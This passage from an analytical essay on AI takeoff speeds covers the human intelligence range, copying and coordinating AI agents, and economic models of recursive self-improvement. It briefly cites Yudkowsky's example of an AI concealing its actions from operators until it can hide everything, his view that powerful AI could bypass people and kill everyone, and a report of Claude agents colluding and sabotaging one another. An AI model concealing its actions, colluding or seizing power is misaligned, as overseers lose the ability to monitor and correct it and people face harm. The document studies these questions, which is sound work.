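Yudkowsky answers that evolution still found a small change that opened up many abilities at once, so such changes exist, whatever evolution was selecting for. Christiano has a reason why the human case might not repeat, but Yudkowsky thinks Christiano then falls back on an intuition that progress is smooth. Ngo doubts that developers always select for the right thing. The field neglected neural networks for years after a critical book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, and developers today may train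 on what is easy to measure and hope it generalises.

Another reply is that most of humans' advantage over chimpanzees comes from culture. According to the cultural intelligence hypothesis, people are not much better than chimpanzees at raw reasoning. In tests, young children outperform chimpanzees mainly at learning from others, by imitation and through language. The timing fits this explanation, because people had roughly modern brains for tens of thousands of years before they had farming, writing or science. Each generation could build on the last only once enough knowledge had accumulated and enough people were sharing it.

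Culture can still produce a sudden change. Ngo points out that raising the chance of copying a skill correctly from 90% to 95% doubles the average number of times people pass it on before someone gets it wrong. If each copy succeeds with probability $p$, the expected number of attempts up to and including the first failure is

$$\frac{1}{1-p},$$

or 10 at 90% and 20 at 95%. At 99% it is 100. A modest improvement in learning can therefore turn a culture that keeps losing its discoveries into one that accumulates them.

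But developers already train language models on much of what humanity has written, so a slightly better model would not gain access to a vast store of unused culture. On this account, the human leap is weak evidence that AI will make a similar one. AIs could start to accumulate a culture of their own, with discoveries that no human made, but we can't infer from the human case how fast it would grow.

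The chimpanzee argument is also in tension with the narrow-range argument, although Yudkowsky makes both. If a small change in brain design can multiply a species' power many times over, similar brains are poor evidence of similar abilities. Einstein's abilities could far exceed the village idiot's even if their brains differ only slightly in design.

### Are humans general at all?

The idea of a single human range assumes that human intelligence is general. In December 2025 Yann LeCun said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence, and called the concept "complete BS". He argued that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to humans. For example, he said people "suck" at chess because they lack the memory to search through many possible moves.

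Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent. But he described brains and AI foundation models as approximate Turing machines, which could in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He was also more impressed by people's invention of chess than by their limits at playing it.

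LeCun and three co-authors continued the argument two months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They concede that Carlsen is far better at chess than most people, but say that he is good only by human standards. They argue that even if brains are approximately Turing machines, people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. People feel general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.

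Universal intelligence has a formal definition, by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. In words, it is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In symbols,

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $E$ is the set of all computable environments, and $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the agent's expected performance in environment $\mu$, on a scale from 0 to 1. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The measure is a weighted average in which simple environments count most. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that takes 20 bits about one in a million.

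This measure is the closest we have to the full scale of minds that Yudkowsky drew. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, treat the theoretical best agent as the endpoint of machine intelligence. No program can compute $K$ for every environment, so nobody can calculate how far apart Einstein and the village idiot are on it. The weights also ignore what people care about. Skill in an environment that takes a million bits to describe would count for almost nothing, even if that environment were a hospital.

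Goldfeder and colleagues object that no system with finite resources could be strong across all computable environments. That is a good reason not to make universal intelligence an engineering target, but a scale can be useful for comparing systems even if none can reach the top.

LeCun is right about performance, since people are bad at many tasks that machines do easily. Hassabis is right that people can learn an unusual variety of things, but his appeal to Turing machines does little to show this. A laptop with unlimited time and memory could also run any learning program, in the same idealised sense, but that doesn't help us predict how soon it would learn a particular job. LeCun's point matters more for takeoff. If evolution fitted people to a narrow set of problems, there is no reason to expect the best human to be near the limit of what is possible on other problems.

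### Why "human level" is a blurred and moving mark

AI systems move up the human range faster in some skills than in others. Alexander thought that self-driving cars in 2017 were much better than people at judging distances and reacting quickly, but much worse at coping with ice or with animals running onto the road. Their overall record fell inside the human range even though few of their separate abilities did. Chess was similar for a while after Deep Blue's victory. People could still use "anti-computer" strategies to beat programs, and a person working with a program could outplay either alone.

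Suppose a job needs five skills, and on each one a novice scores 20, a typical worker 50 and the best human 80. An AI scores 95 on four of the skills and 10 on the fifth. Its average is 78, nearly the level of the best human. But if the weakest skill determines how well the job gets done, the AI is worse than a novice, who scores 20 on every skill.

Now suppose that only the fifth skill improves, by 10 points a year. The AI takes four years to match a typical worker on it, and is better than any human at the other four throughout. Similarly, if AGI is defined strictly as matching people at nearly everything, the first system to qualify would be far better than them at much of it. Part of what people imagine happening during takeoff would then happen before AGI arrived. Real AI systems have similarly uneven abilities, as GPT-5's poor long-term memory showed.

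Human performance changes too. AI Impacts thinks the human chess record is probably higher than it would have been without machines, because top players learn from them. Carlsen has called AlphaZero his hero, and commentators saw its influence on his play. Most human abilities depend on tools and other people. Someone who cannot multiply two three-digit numbers mentally can do it with a pencil, and with a calculator can do it faster than any unaided genius.

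So anyone who claims that AI has reached human level at a job needs to say whether the human has a library, a computer, colleagues or another AI. If people may use the latest AI, the standard rises with every release, and a machine can beat every unaided expert while still adding something to an expert's work. Excluding AI keeps the standard fixed, but fewer and fewer real workplaces match it. Genewein and colleagues avoid the problem in their definition of superintelligence by giving the human experts only the technology of 2010.

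### What the range implies for takeoff

The AI Impacts studies make it hard to believe that AI must cross the human range in a day, or that progress automatically speeds up when AI reaches the level of an average person. Chess programs passed through that level at an unremarkable pace. The similarity of human brains is not by itself a reason to expect AI to cross the range quickly.

The studies are also weak evidence that going from AGI to the level of the best human will take decades. They measured slow, specialised progress, mostly in games, and effective compute now grows several times as fast as chips alone improved. Developers now train one system on thousands of tasks, so a better method can improve many abilities at once. The recent crossings of the human range in mathematics and on ARC-AGI-3 are consistent with a period of months to a few years for tasks with checkable answers, but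 no comparable record exists for running a company or choosing a research programme.

Most definitions put superintelligence well above the best human, so even an exact measurement of the human range would cover only the first part of takeoff. We can't infer from the distance between the village idiot and Einstein how hard it would be to go beyond Einstein. Chess programs kept improving at about the same rate for at least 14 years after they passed every human, so in that game progress neither slowed nor sped up at the top of the human range.

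But the historical crossing times are less informative if AI starts to improve itself, and AI Impacts makes an exception for that case. No chess program ever helped to write its successor. If an AI did, the human range would be just as wide, but the speed of progress would depend on how capable the AI already was.

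## Why might AGI lead quickly to superintelligence?

I. J. Good's 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion starts with an "ultraintelligent machine", which by most definitions is already a superintelligence. The argument therefore gives a reason to expect progress to continue beyond superintelligence, but no reason to expect a machine with a typical person's abilities to become superintelligent.

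David Chalmers supplied the missing steps in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He distinguished between human-level AI, AI more intelligent than any human, and superintelligence, and he argued for each step separately. Combining his reasoning with Good's gives this argument:

1. People will build AGI.
2. They will build it by a method they can extend, so they will also be able to build AI that is better than any human at designing AI.
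3. That AI will be able to design a better AI than itself.
4. The better AI will also be a better designer, so the process can repeat many times.
5. All the steps after AGI will take only months or a few years.
6. Therefore, superintelligence will follow quickly after AGI.

Premise 5 includes the word "quickly", while Chalmers's own version says only that each stage comes "soon after" the last. Suppose that superintelligence is 20 rounds of redesign beyond AGI. Takeoff would last about nine months if each round took two weeks, but 40 years if each took two years. The first four premises could be true in either case. The philosopher David Thorstad describes the singularity hypothesis as the claim that self-improving AI will grow more intelligent at a rapidly accelerating rate. Premises 3 and 4 don't establish that acceleration.

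The scaling claim makes premise 2 easier to believe, because a method that reached AGI by adding compute can presumably go further with more. But it gives little support to premise 5, since under scaling laws each further step takes more compute than the last.

AGI could also lead to superintelligence without designing its own successors. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes, only one of which is recursive self-improvement. In the others, developers keep scaling, large numbers of AGIs work together, or researchers find a new paradigm. Several of these routes could happen at once.

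The gap between AGI and superintelligence might also be smaller than the definitions suggest, because the first AGI will probably already be superhuman at many tasks. Developers would then only have to improve its weaker abilities. But those would be the abilities they had found hardest to improve, so even a few could take a long time to fix.

### Copying and speed

Training another experienced human engineer takes years, but a company could copy an AGI engineer along with everything it had learned on the job.

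The forum post *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* estimates how many copies of a model a company could run on the chips it used for training. Training on a token takes about three times as many operations as generating one. Chips that trained a model on $D$ tokens in $T$ seconds could therefore generate $3D$ tokens in the same time. If each instance of the model generates $v$ tokens a second,

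$$\text{instances} = \frac{3D}{T\,v}$$

A 100-day training run of $10^{26}$ operations would need about 29,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed. At Hoffmann's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, the model would have about 0.9 trillion parameters and train on 18 trillion tokens. The same chips could then generate about 6.3 million tokens a second, enough to run 127,000 instances of the model at 50 tokens a second each.

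Assume that each instance gets as much done in an hour as a person does. It can work all 8,760 hours of the year, while a full-time employee works about 2,000. The 127,000 instances would then do the work of about 560,000 people. The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption | Instances | Equivalent full-time workers |
|---|---|---|
| Example above | 127,000 | 560,000 |
| Each instance works five times as fast as a person | 127,000 | 2.8 million |
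| Chips are a tenth as efficient at generating text as at training | 12,700 | 56,000 |
| AGI needs 1,000 times as many tokens to do the same work | 127 | 560 |
| A one-gigawatt site with about 714,000 chips | 3.1 million | 14 million |

The fourth row shows that the size of the initial AI workforce depends heavily on how developers reach AGI. If a larger model can do the work with an ordinary amount of reasoning, its developer will have a huge workforce as soon as training ends. If AGI first appears as a system that needs enormous chains of thought, the same chips might do only the work of a medium-sized company.

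Even a small AI workforce could grow quickly. If the compute needed to run a model keeps falling fourfold a year, a company with a fixed compute budget could go from 127,000 instances to about two million in two years. If effective compute kept growing tenfold a year for a decade, developers could run about ten billion instances for each one they run today.

But a large workforce is not necessarily a superintelligent one. Genewein and colleagues set the bar for superintelligence at the work of tens of thousands of experts over ten years. For 30,000 experts, that is 300,000 years of work, which a tenfold speed-up would fit into a single year. The 127,000 instances supply more than that, 560,000 years of work in a year, but AGI only has to match a typical person, and half a million people with no gift for physics would probably not have come up with general relativity. Copying comes closest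 to producing superintelligence in fields where the AGI already works at expert level.

Thinking faster also has advantages that adding copies can't provide. Some steps in a project have to wait for the results of others. If a fraction $q$ of the work has to happen in sequence and $n$ agents can share the rest perfectly, they finish faster than one agent by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{q + (1-q)/n}$$

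If a tenth of the work must be done in sequence, ten agents finish 5.3 times as fast as one, and 1,000 agents finish 9.9 times as fast. No number of agents can finish ten times as fast. If every agent also thinks five times as fast, the limit rises from 10 to 50, provided the sequential steps consist of thinking and not, for example, waiting for cells to grow.

Copies of an AI can also share what they learn. People have to put their experience into words, which others then have to study. Genewein and colleagues point out that identical AI instances could pass on the weight changes that learning produces. A lesson one instance learned from a customer could then reach 127,000 others without any teaching.

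### What groups of agents can do

How much a workforce of AI agents can accomplish depends on how well it divides up problems and combines the results. Early evidence that agents can do this is encouraging. According to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together*, a version of Claude that used several agents beat a single Claude Opus 4 by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal test of research tasks. Part of the gain probably came from the extra compute that several agents use.

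*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) compared agents working alone with the same number communicating through a shared folder, without assigned roles. On ARC-AGI-3 games, a team of $k$ agents succeeded as often as $4k$ independent ones, and the advantage grew with the size of the team. Teams also reliably solved a task that no single agent could solve. However, the model used for the ARC-AGI-3 games, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was weak at them, and even the largest teams solved only about 8% of the tasks.

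In another test, Park and colleagues asked agents to write the smallest possible program that could recognise handwritten digits with high accuracy. The best human solution was 2,461 bytes, the best from a single agent was 3,160, and the best from a team of four agents was 1,957. In this task, an agent can measure its progress exactly and pass useful tricks to the others. Park and colleagues found that independent agents may do better when compute is limited or when there is no clear measure of progress, as in a lot of real work.

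Jack Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 475* that Toby Ord found that using ten times as many agents helps only as much as letting a single agent think for three to five times as many tokens. In one case, four agents matched a single agent's performance but used twice as many tokens in total. Each used half as many tokens as the single agent, so in theory the group could finish in half the time. If $n$ agents are equivalent to one agent using $n^{\lambda}$ times as many tokens, Ord's range implies that $\lambda$ is between about 0.5 and 0.7. The table extends this to groups far larger than anyone has tested.

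| Agents | Equivalent increase in one agent's tokens |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3–5× |
| 1,000 | 27–125× |
| 1,000,000 | about 700–16,000× |

How useful these returns are depends on what the agents are for. A thousand agents would be roughly equivalent to the hundredfold increase in answering compute that took o1 from 20% to 80% on a competition mathematics test. But if performance rises by a similar amount with each tenfold increase in tokens, a million agents provide only three or four of those tenfold increases. They could do a vast amount of work at the difficulty they can already handle, but might still be unable to solve much harder problems.

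That is close to the objection in Naam (2026), *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* Naam accepts that more agents solve many problems faster, but finds that their gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. On this view, even a billion copies of today's models would struggle to keep making breakthroughs on the hardest problems. Ord interprets the diminishing returns differently. He had hoped that $\lambda$ would be lower, which would have made an intelligence explosion less likely.

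Human groups also have diminishing returns, and Clark notes that swarms of agents seem to behave much like teams of people in this respect. If both lose efficiency at a similar rate, diminishing returns don't stop AIs from matching a large group of human experts, but the AIs need either comparable numbers or better individual members. Naam's objection is therefore stronger against the idea that AGI could go far beyond large human organisations simply by making more copies.

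The economist Phil Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that only a limited number of researchers can work usefully at once. He gives the example of engineers trying to speed up production at a robot factory. However many engineers join the team, they can't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. A good simulator would let them test many changes at once, but someone has to build it first.

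Copies may also think too much alike. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Today's AI instances share biases much more than people do, though developers could eventually train them to differ more than any human team. As colleagues, AI instances would have the advantage that a new one can start with everything the others know. Trammell expects the switch from human to machine researchers to bring a large one-time improvement in coordination, after which the limit may apply again.

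AI agents do not yet work together especially well. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of Claude agents failed to coordinate, colluded and sabotaged one another. Agents work together efficiently when one can use another like a tool, with a clear request and a clear result, but they have more trouble with long-lasting peers that have their own goals. Epoch AI expects developers to start training models to create and coordinate other agents as needed, so results from models without that training may understate what groups of agents can do.

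OpenAI's solution to a Navier–Stokes problem, which reportedly used 10,000 agents, shows that large groups of agents can at least take part in solving the hardest problems, but not how many of those agents were necessary. Finding that out would require giving the same model the same problem with 100 agents and with 1,000.

### A new paradigm could make takeoff more sudden

AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that large language models can scale to superintelligence, yet he expects a much faster takeoff than most people who think these models can. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that researchers will eventually find a method closer to the way the human brain learns. He estimates that improving this method from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent would then take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research. Thirty researchers could do even the upper figure in a year. Byrnes contrasts this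 with *AI 2027*, which implies that the same progress takes millions of person-years.

Byrnes argues that even an early, crude language model can produce something useful because it learns by imitating human text, whereas a brain-like system would have to work things out from experience. He thinks such a system would look unimpressive until its main learning algorithm was nearly right, so most of the research would come before anyone noticed. After that, one design could learn almost any job, just as billions of people with essentially the same brain design have learned every existing profession.

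He also expects the new method to need "frighteningly little training compute". By Greenblatt's estimate of the brain's computation, the 29,000 chips in the earlier example could do a human lifetime's worth of computation in about seven hours, and a gigawatt site could do it in under 20 minutes. A real system might not be able to learn that fast, since it would need experiences to learn from and some lessons depend on earlier ones. But if language models stall after companies have built huge data centres for them, those data centres would be available to whoever finds the better method.

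According to this argument, even if scaling alone can't produce AGI, that is no reason to expect a slow takeoff. It could delay AGI and make the step from AGI to superintelligence more abrupt.

The weakest part of the argument is the estimate of 0 to 30 person-years. A method with a simple core can still need years of work. The main ideas behind language models would fit in a short guide, but researchers needed many years to make the models this good. A new method would probably work badly at first too. Researchers could combine an early version with language models, or make up for its inefficiency with enormous amounts of compute, so it could become useful well before it became superintelligent.

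Evolution provides some evidence for this gradual picture. Brains evolved through small changes, most of which had to be useful at the time, so the brain's learning method probably consists of many parts that help on their own. Byrnes could reply that engineers might copy the parts in a different order. Someone copying a steam engine piece by piece might have nothing that worked until the last piece was in place. In his view, the essential piece is the cortex, and AI researchers already know and use most of the others.

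Byrnes shows that a very sudden takeoff is possible even if today's methods fall short of AGI. But his estimate of the research needed is a judgement about how simple the new method will be, because nobody can measure that research before the method exists.

### The case for a gradual passage

Paul Christiano's 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds" is the best-known general case for a gradual takeoff. He argues that before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably have a slightly worse one. That AI would already change the world almost as much, so economic growth would speed up before superintelligence arrived. He defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

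A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, compared with the roughly 3% that Christiano takes as normal. Growth in his slow takeoff would be faster than any the world economy has seen, and most people outside this debate would call it fast.

In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky replies that there is always a precursor, but it may have had no noticeable effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it was a pile of material that could almost sustain one. AlphaGo added little to earlier AI techniques, yet it broke the trend in Go. Effects can also depend on thresholds. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing from its operators would have reason to wait and act only once it could hide everything.

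The past few years fit Christiano's expectation fairly well. Models have improved through a long series of releases, and even OpenAI's sudden improvement in pretraining loss in 2026 didn't cause a matching jump in the capability indexes. But continuous progress can still be fast. METR's measure of the longest tasks AI can complete has recently been growing about tenfold a year, and an AI could go from AGI to superintelligence just as continuously within a few years. The argument is therefore stronger against an overnight jump than against the takeoff claim.

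The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky at length in 2008, disputes that one project could suddenly pull ahead of the others. He expects AI to improve through many modest innovations, most of them specific to particular tasks, which developers will copy or buy from one another. He argues that a capable system needs a lot of detailed knowledge as well as a good general design, and that no single team can produce all that knowledge quickly.

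Hanson has argued, however, that farming and industry each dramatically increased economic growth, and that a similar change could make the world economy double in weeks or months. He differs from Good mainly in expecting the acceleration to happen across the whole economy rather than inside one machine. His argument against Good's picture is somewhat weaker now that one training run improves performance on thousands of tasks. It still has some force for work that depends on unwritten knowledge, such as how a particular hospital or factory operates.

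Physical experiments are harder to speed up. An AI can design a better drug trial, but it still has to wait two years to learn what the drug does to patients over that time. Clark quotes a paper by Google DeepMind researchers who expect physical resources and testing to limit AI scientists more than a shortage of promising ideas. He also describes SciUniverse, a set of 92 tasks in a partly automated laboratory, which include preparing samples, operating instruments and learning from one experiment to the next. The best model, Claude Fable 5.1, passed 45.3% of them at about $41 a task.

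AI could reduce the delay by choosing more informative experiments, running more of them at once and replacing some with simulations. But an accurate simulation requires knowing how the system works, which is often what the experiment is meant to find out. Mathematics and much of programming need no laboratory, so we should expect AI to reach superhuman levels in them earlier than in biology or medicine. A definition of superintelligence that covers virtually all fields will therefore give a later date.

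An AI learning to run an organisation would face a similar problem. Much of what a good manager knows comes from making decisions and seeing how they turn out over months or years. An AI that no organisation uses can't get that experience, however fast it thinks. One that works in thousands of companies could get it much faster than any person, but only if those companies let it make decisions.

### Ability and its effects in the world

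Narayanan and the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the world gradually because people and institutions adopt new technology slowly. Factories could buy electric motors in the late nineteenth century, but the largest gains in productivity came decades later, after owners had redesigned their buildings and how people worked in them. Safety rules, legal liability and customers' distrust can also slow the adoption of AI. Genewein and colleagues consider it a real possibility that AGI's effects will be no larger than those of the internet or the smartphone, and will come at a pace societies can adapt to.

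Slow adoption would mainly delay the effects of AI, but the takeoff claim is about its abilities. A superintelligence could exist for years before hospitals were allowed to use it. Yudkowsky accepts much of the argument about adoption. He says that designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would make little difference, because most of the delay comes from bureaucracy. He therefore expects economic growth to stay near its usual rate until AI is powerful enough to bypass people entirely, at which point he expects it to kill everyone.

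In Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra describes a fast view in which AI rapidly improves its own software and its cognitive abilities rise quickly, while physical technology hardly changes. People outside the AI companies might see little change until the software was vastly superhuman. Weak economic growth would therefore be poor evidence that superintelligence is far away.

The distinction also limits what believers in a fast takeoff can conclude. Genewein and colleagues stress that superintelligence would not be all-powerful. It might not be able to cure ageing or restore the climate, and even with a correct plan, a new power station would take time to build. So even if AI surpasses every human expert by a certain date, the economy may not look very different a year later.

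Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that some tasks, such as forecasting political events, have so much unavoidable uncertainty that no system can do them much better than trained people. If they are right, more intelligence will make little difference to those tasks. This could be true of elections and wars without being true of mathematics or chip design, so the argument is about where superintelligence would matter. It is also a reason to be careful with definitions that require superintelligence to far surpass people at everything.

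Slow adoption by companies can still indirectly slow AGI's improvement. Developers will have less revenue to spend on chips and less data from real work, which AI could use to learn jobs whose results no program can check. The delay would be greatest for skills such as management and medicine, and smallest for AI research, which developers can do on their own computers without waiting for customers to adopt AGI.

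## Under what conditions would self-improving AI keep accelerating?

AI research is unusual because it can improve the AI that does the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that this doesn't guarantee an intelligence explosion, although I. J. Good thought one would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Each improvement may be harder to find than the last, or research may run short of something that better AI doesn't supply. Progress keeps accelerating only if AI's contribution to research grows faster than these obstacles do.

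### The standard model

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for how research improves technology. Economists now apply it to AI software:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much AI work a company gets from a given amount of compute. $L$ is the amount of research labour, and $\delta$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$, which is at most 1, measures how well researchers work in parallel. If they duplicate one another's work, $\lambda$ is below 1, and twice as many researchers make less than twice the progress. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers and a positive $\beta$, the growth rate of $A$ falls as $A$ rises.

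Now suppose that AI does all the research. The amount of research labour is then the company's compute, $C$, multiplied by the efficiency of its software, so $L = CA$. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta} = kA^{p}, \qquad p = 1 + \lambda - \beta$$

If compute stays fixed, $k = \delta C^{\lambda}$ is a constant. Improving the software supplies more researchers, which adds $\lambda$ to the exponent, but it also uses up the easier ideas, which subtracts $\beta$.

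The growth rate of $A$ is $kA^{p-1}$. It rises as AI improves if $p$ is above 1, stays constant if $p$ is exactly 1, and falls if $p$ is below 1. Since $p$ exceeds 1 exactly when $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$, the condition for acceleration is

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} > 1$$

This ratio, the returns to research ($r$), is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If $r$ is 1.5, doubling the total research ever done makes AI 2.8 times as efficient, so the company can run 2.8 times as many AI researchers. The next doubling requires twice as much research, so the larger workforce finishes it in less time. If $r$ is 0.7, the company can run only 1.6 times as many researchers, and the next doubling takes longer.

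Some papers, including *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) from the research organisation Forethought, write $r$ for the exponent $p$. The returns to research and $p$ both equal 1 at the threshold, but they differ elsewhere. With $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.4$, for example, the returns to research are 1.5 and $p$ is 1.2.

To see how much the exponent matters, suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes four months. Each later doubling takes $2^{1-p}$ times as long as the one before.

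| Exponent $p$ | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.1 months | 23 months |
| 1.0 | 4 months | 40 months |
| 0.8 | 14 months | 81 months |

Ten doublings make AI about a thousand times as efficient. All three companies start at the same speed, but one completes ten doublings in under two years and another needs almost seven. If $p$ stayed at 1.2 forever, the doublings would get shorter so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 31 months. Mathematicians call the end of that period a singularity. People who use these models generally take it as a sign that the equation stops being accurate before then, because something in the real world will slow the process down.

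The model describes growth in the quantity of AI labour, not in intelligence. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats this as a lower bound on what could happen, because AIs doing research could also work on making their successors more intelligent. The lower bound holds only if a larger number of these AIs can keep finding improvements without becoming more intelligent.

### What do past rates of progress imply?

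Researchers can estimate $r$ without measuring $\lambda$ and $\beta$ separately. If efficiency has grown at a steady rate, the growing difficulty of research must have cancelled out the growth in research effort. It follows that

$$r = \frac{g_A}{g_R}$$

where $g_A$ is the growth rate of efficiency and $g_R$ is the growth rate of research effort.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson took this approach in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They collected estimates of how long the efficiency of AI training takes to double, which ranged from 25 days for the video game Dota to 16 months for image recognition. They gave the most weight to language models. One estimate for these was eight months, with a range of five to 14, but it was probably too long because it left out improvements in post-training. A second estimate, based on the falling price of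 running models, was 3.6 months, but some of that fall came from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. They settled on six months and compared this with growth in the number of researchers.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) adds an estimate that relies mainly on how fast the compute needed to run a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen. He compares it with earlier estimates by Eth and Davidson, by Ege Erdil and colleagues, by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, and by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

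| Estimate | Evidence | Central value of $r$ | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues (2024) | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson (2025) | Several fields of AI | Not given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
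| Tadepalli (2026) | Language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but four of the six ranges include values both above and below 1. The policy paper *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence "preliminary and sometimes mixed" but concludes that the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns.

Serious estimates of how fast algorithms improve differ enough to change the answer, ranging from a doubling of efficiency each year to a sixfold gain. Tadepalli assumes that research effort has grown about 2.4-fold a year, based on staff numbers at the leading companies. On that assumption, $r$ would be about 0.8 if efficiency doubled each year, 1.3 if it tripled, and 2.1 if it grew sixfold.

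The estimate of $r$ also depends on how research effort is measured. Researchers need chips for their experiments, and companies have been adding chips even faster than staff. Cunningham and colleagues count both, and assume that staff, chips and efficiency have each grown roughly threefold a year. Their estimate of $r$ is therefore exactly 1, the boundary between acceleration and slowdown.

### Do ideas get harder to find too quickly?

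Thorstad doubts that self-improvement could keep accelerating because good ideas get harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found evidence of this in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required more and more research effort. AI developers have also used up some easy gains. Once they have removed duplicate text from their training data, or corrected the balance between model size and data, they can't make the same gain again.

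Believers in an intelligence explosion can accept all of this, because the standard model already includes it as $\beta$. Bloom's findings show that a fixed number of researchers would make slower and slower progress. But unlike a better seed, which doesn't create more agricultural scientists, a more efficient AI lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. Continued acceleration depends on whether their number grows fast enough to make up for the harder problems. Researchers estimate $r$ to try to answer this, and their estimates already include the effect of ideas having become harder to find in the past.

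The reply is weaker if $\beta$ rises in the future. Every estimate in the table describes past progress, but an intelligence explosion would extend that progress by many more doublings. The remaining improvements could get harder to find much faster than past ones did.

Cunningham and colleagues expect at least some temporary "growth spurts", because AI will be better at improving some parts of AI development than others. Some parts also have limited room for improvement. If the low-level code that runs a model on its chips already uses half of their capacity, perfecting it can only double the speed. Progress will also slow if one necessary part doesn't improve. Suppose that two steps each use half the compute needed to train a model. If AI makes one step ten times as efficient but can't improve the other, the whole process becomes only 1.8 times as efficient. Even if the first step needed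 no compute at all, the whole process would be only twice as efficient.

### When AI can do only part of the research

Tadepalli rejects the standard model's assumption that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. If the assumption were true, some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's early GPT models.

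His own model divides research into tasks AI can do and tasks that still need people. AI can improve by becoming more efficient at tasks it already does or by becoming capable of new ones. Sustained acceleration requires both. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the overall pace. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more tasks.

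The most research that a fixed human staff could do with unlimited AI labour is

$$L(1-\alpha)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

where $L$ is now the amount of human labour, $\alpha$ is the share of tasks AI can do, and $\sigma$ shows how easily more work on one task can make up for less work on another. Tadepalli uses $\sigma = 0.61$. The table compares this with the case where $\sigma$ is zero and no task can make up for another.

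| Share of tasks AI can do | Maximum speed-up in research effort, $\sigma = 0.61$ | Maximum speed-up in research effort, $\sigma = 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6× | 2× |
| 90% | about 370× | 10× |
| 99% | about 130,000× | 100× |

These are limits, and a company would need enormous amounts of AI labour to approach them. They show that research can accelerate without AI automating every task, but that the remaining human tasks can matter a great deal.

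Tadepalli estimates capability growth from METR's time horizons. He calculates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI do about 60% of the work that previously needed people. After adjusting for the share of this growth that comes from added compute, he gets capability returns of 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. Like $r$, this figure has to exceed 1 for progress to keep accelerating. Efficiency returns are lower, at 1.07 (see the earlier table), so in his model efficiency is more likely to limit acceleration.

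Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of them. He warns that this figure depends on the ranges he chose, so it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. A more robust finding is that the return on efficiency was the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other quantities together.

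The estimate for capability is probably too optimistic, though. A program can check most of METR's tasks, and AI has done worse on messy tasks and on work that needs judgement. If those are the tasks that remain after AI has automated the rest, each doubling of the time horizon may remove much less than 60% of the human work.

Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to list research tasks. They ask how much each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research effort. They write this gain as $\varepsilon$, and their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

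$$1 \times 6.5 \times \varepsilon > 1$$

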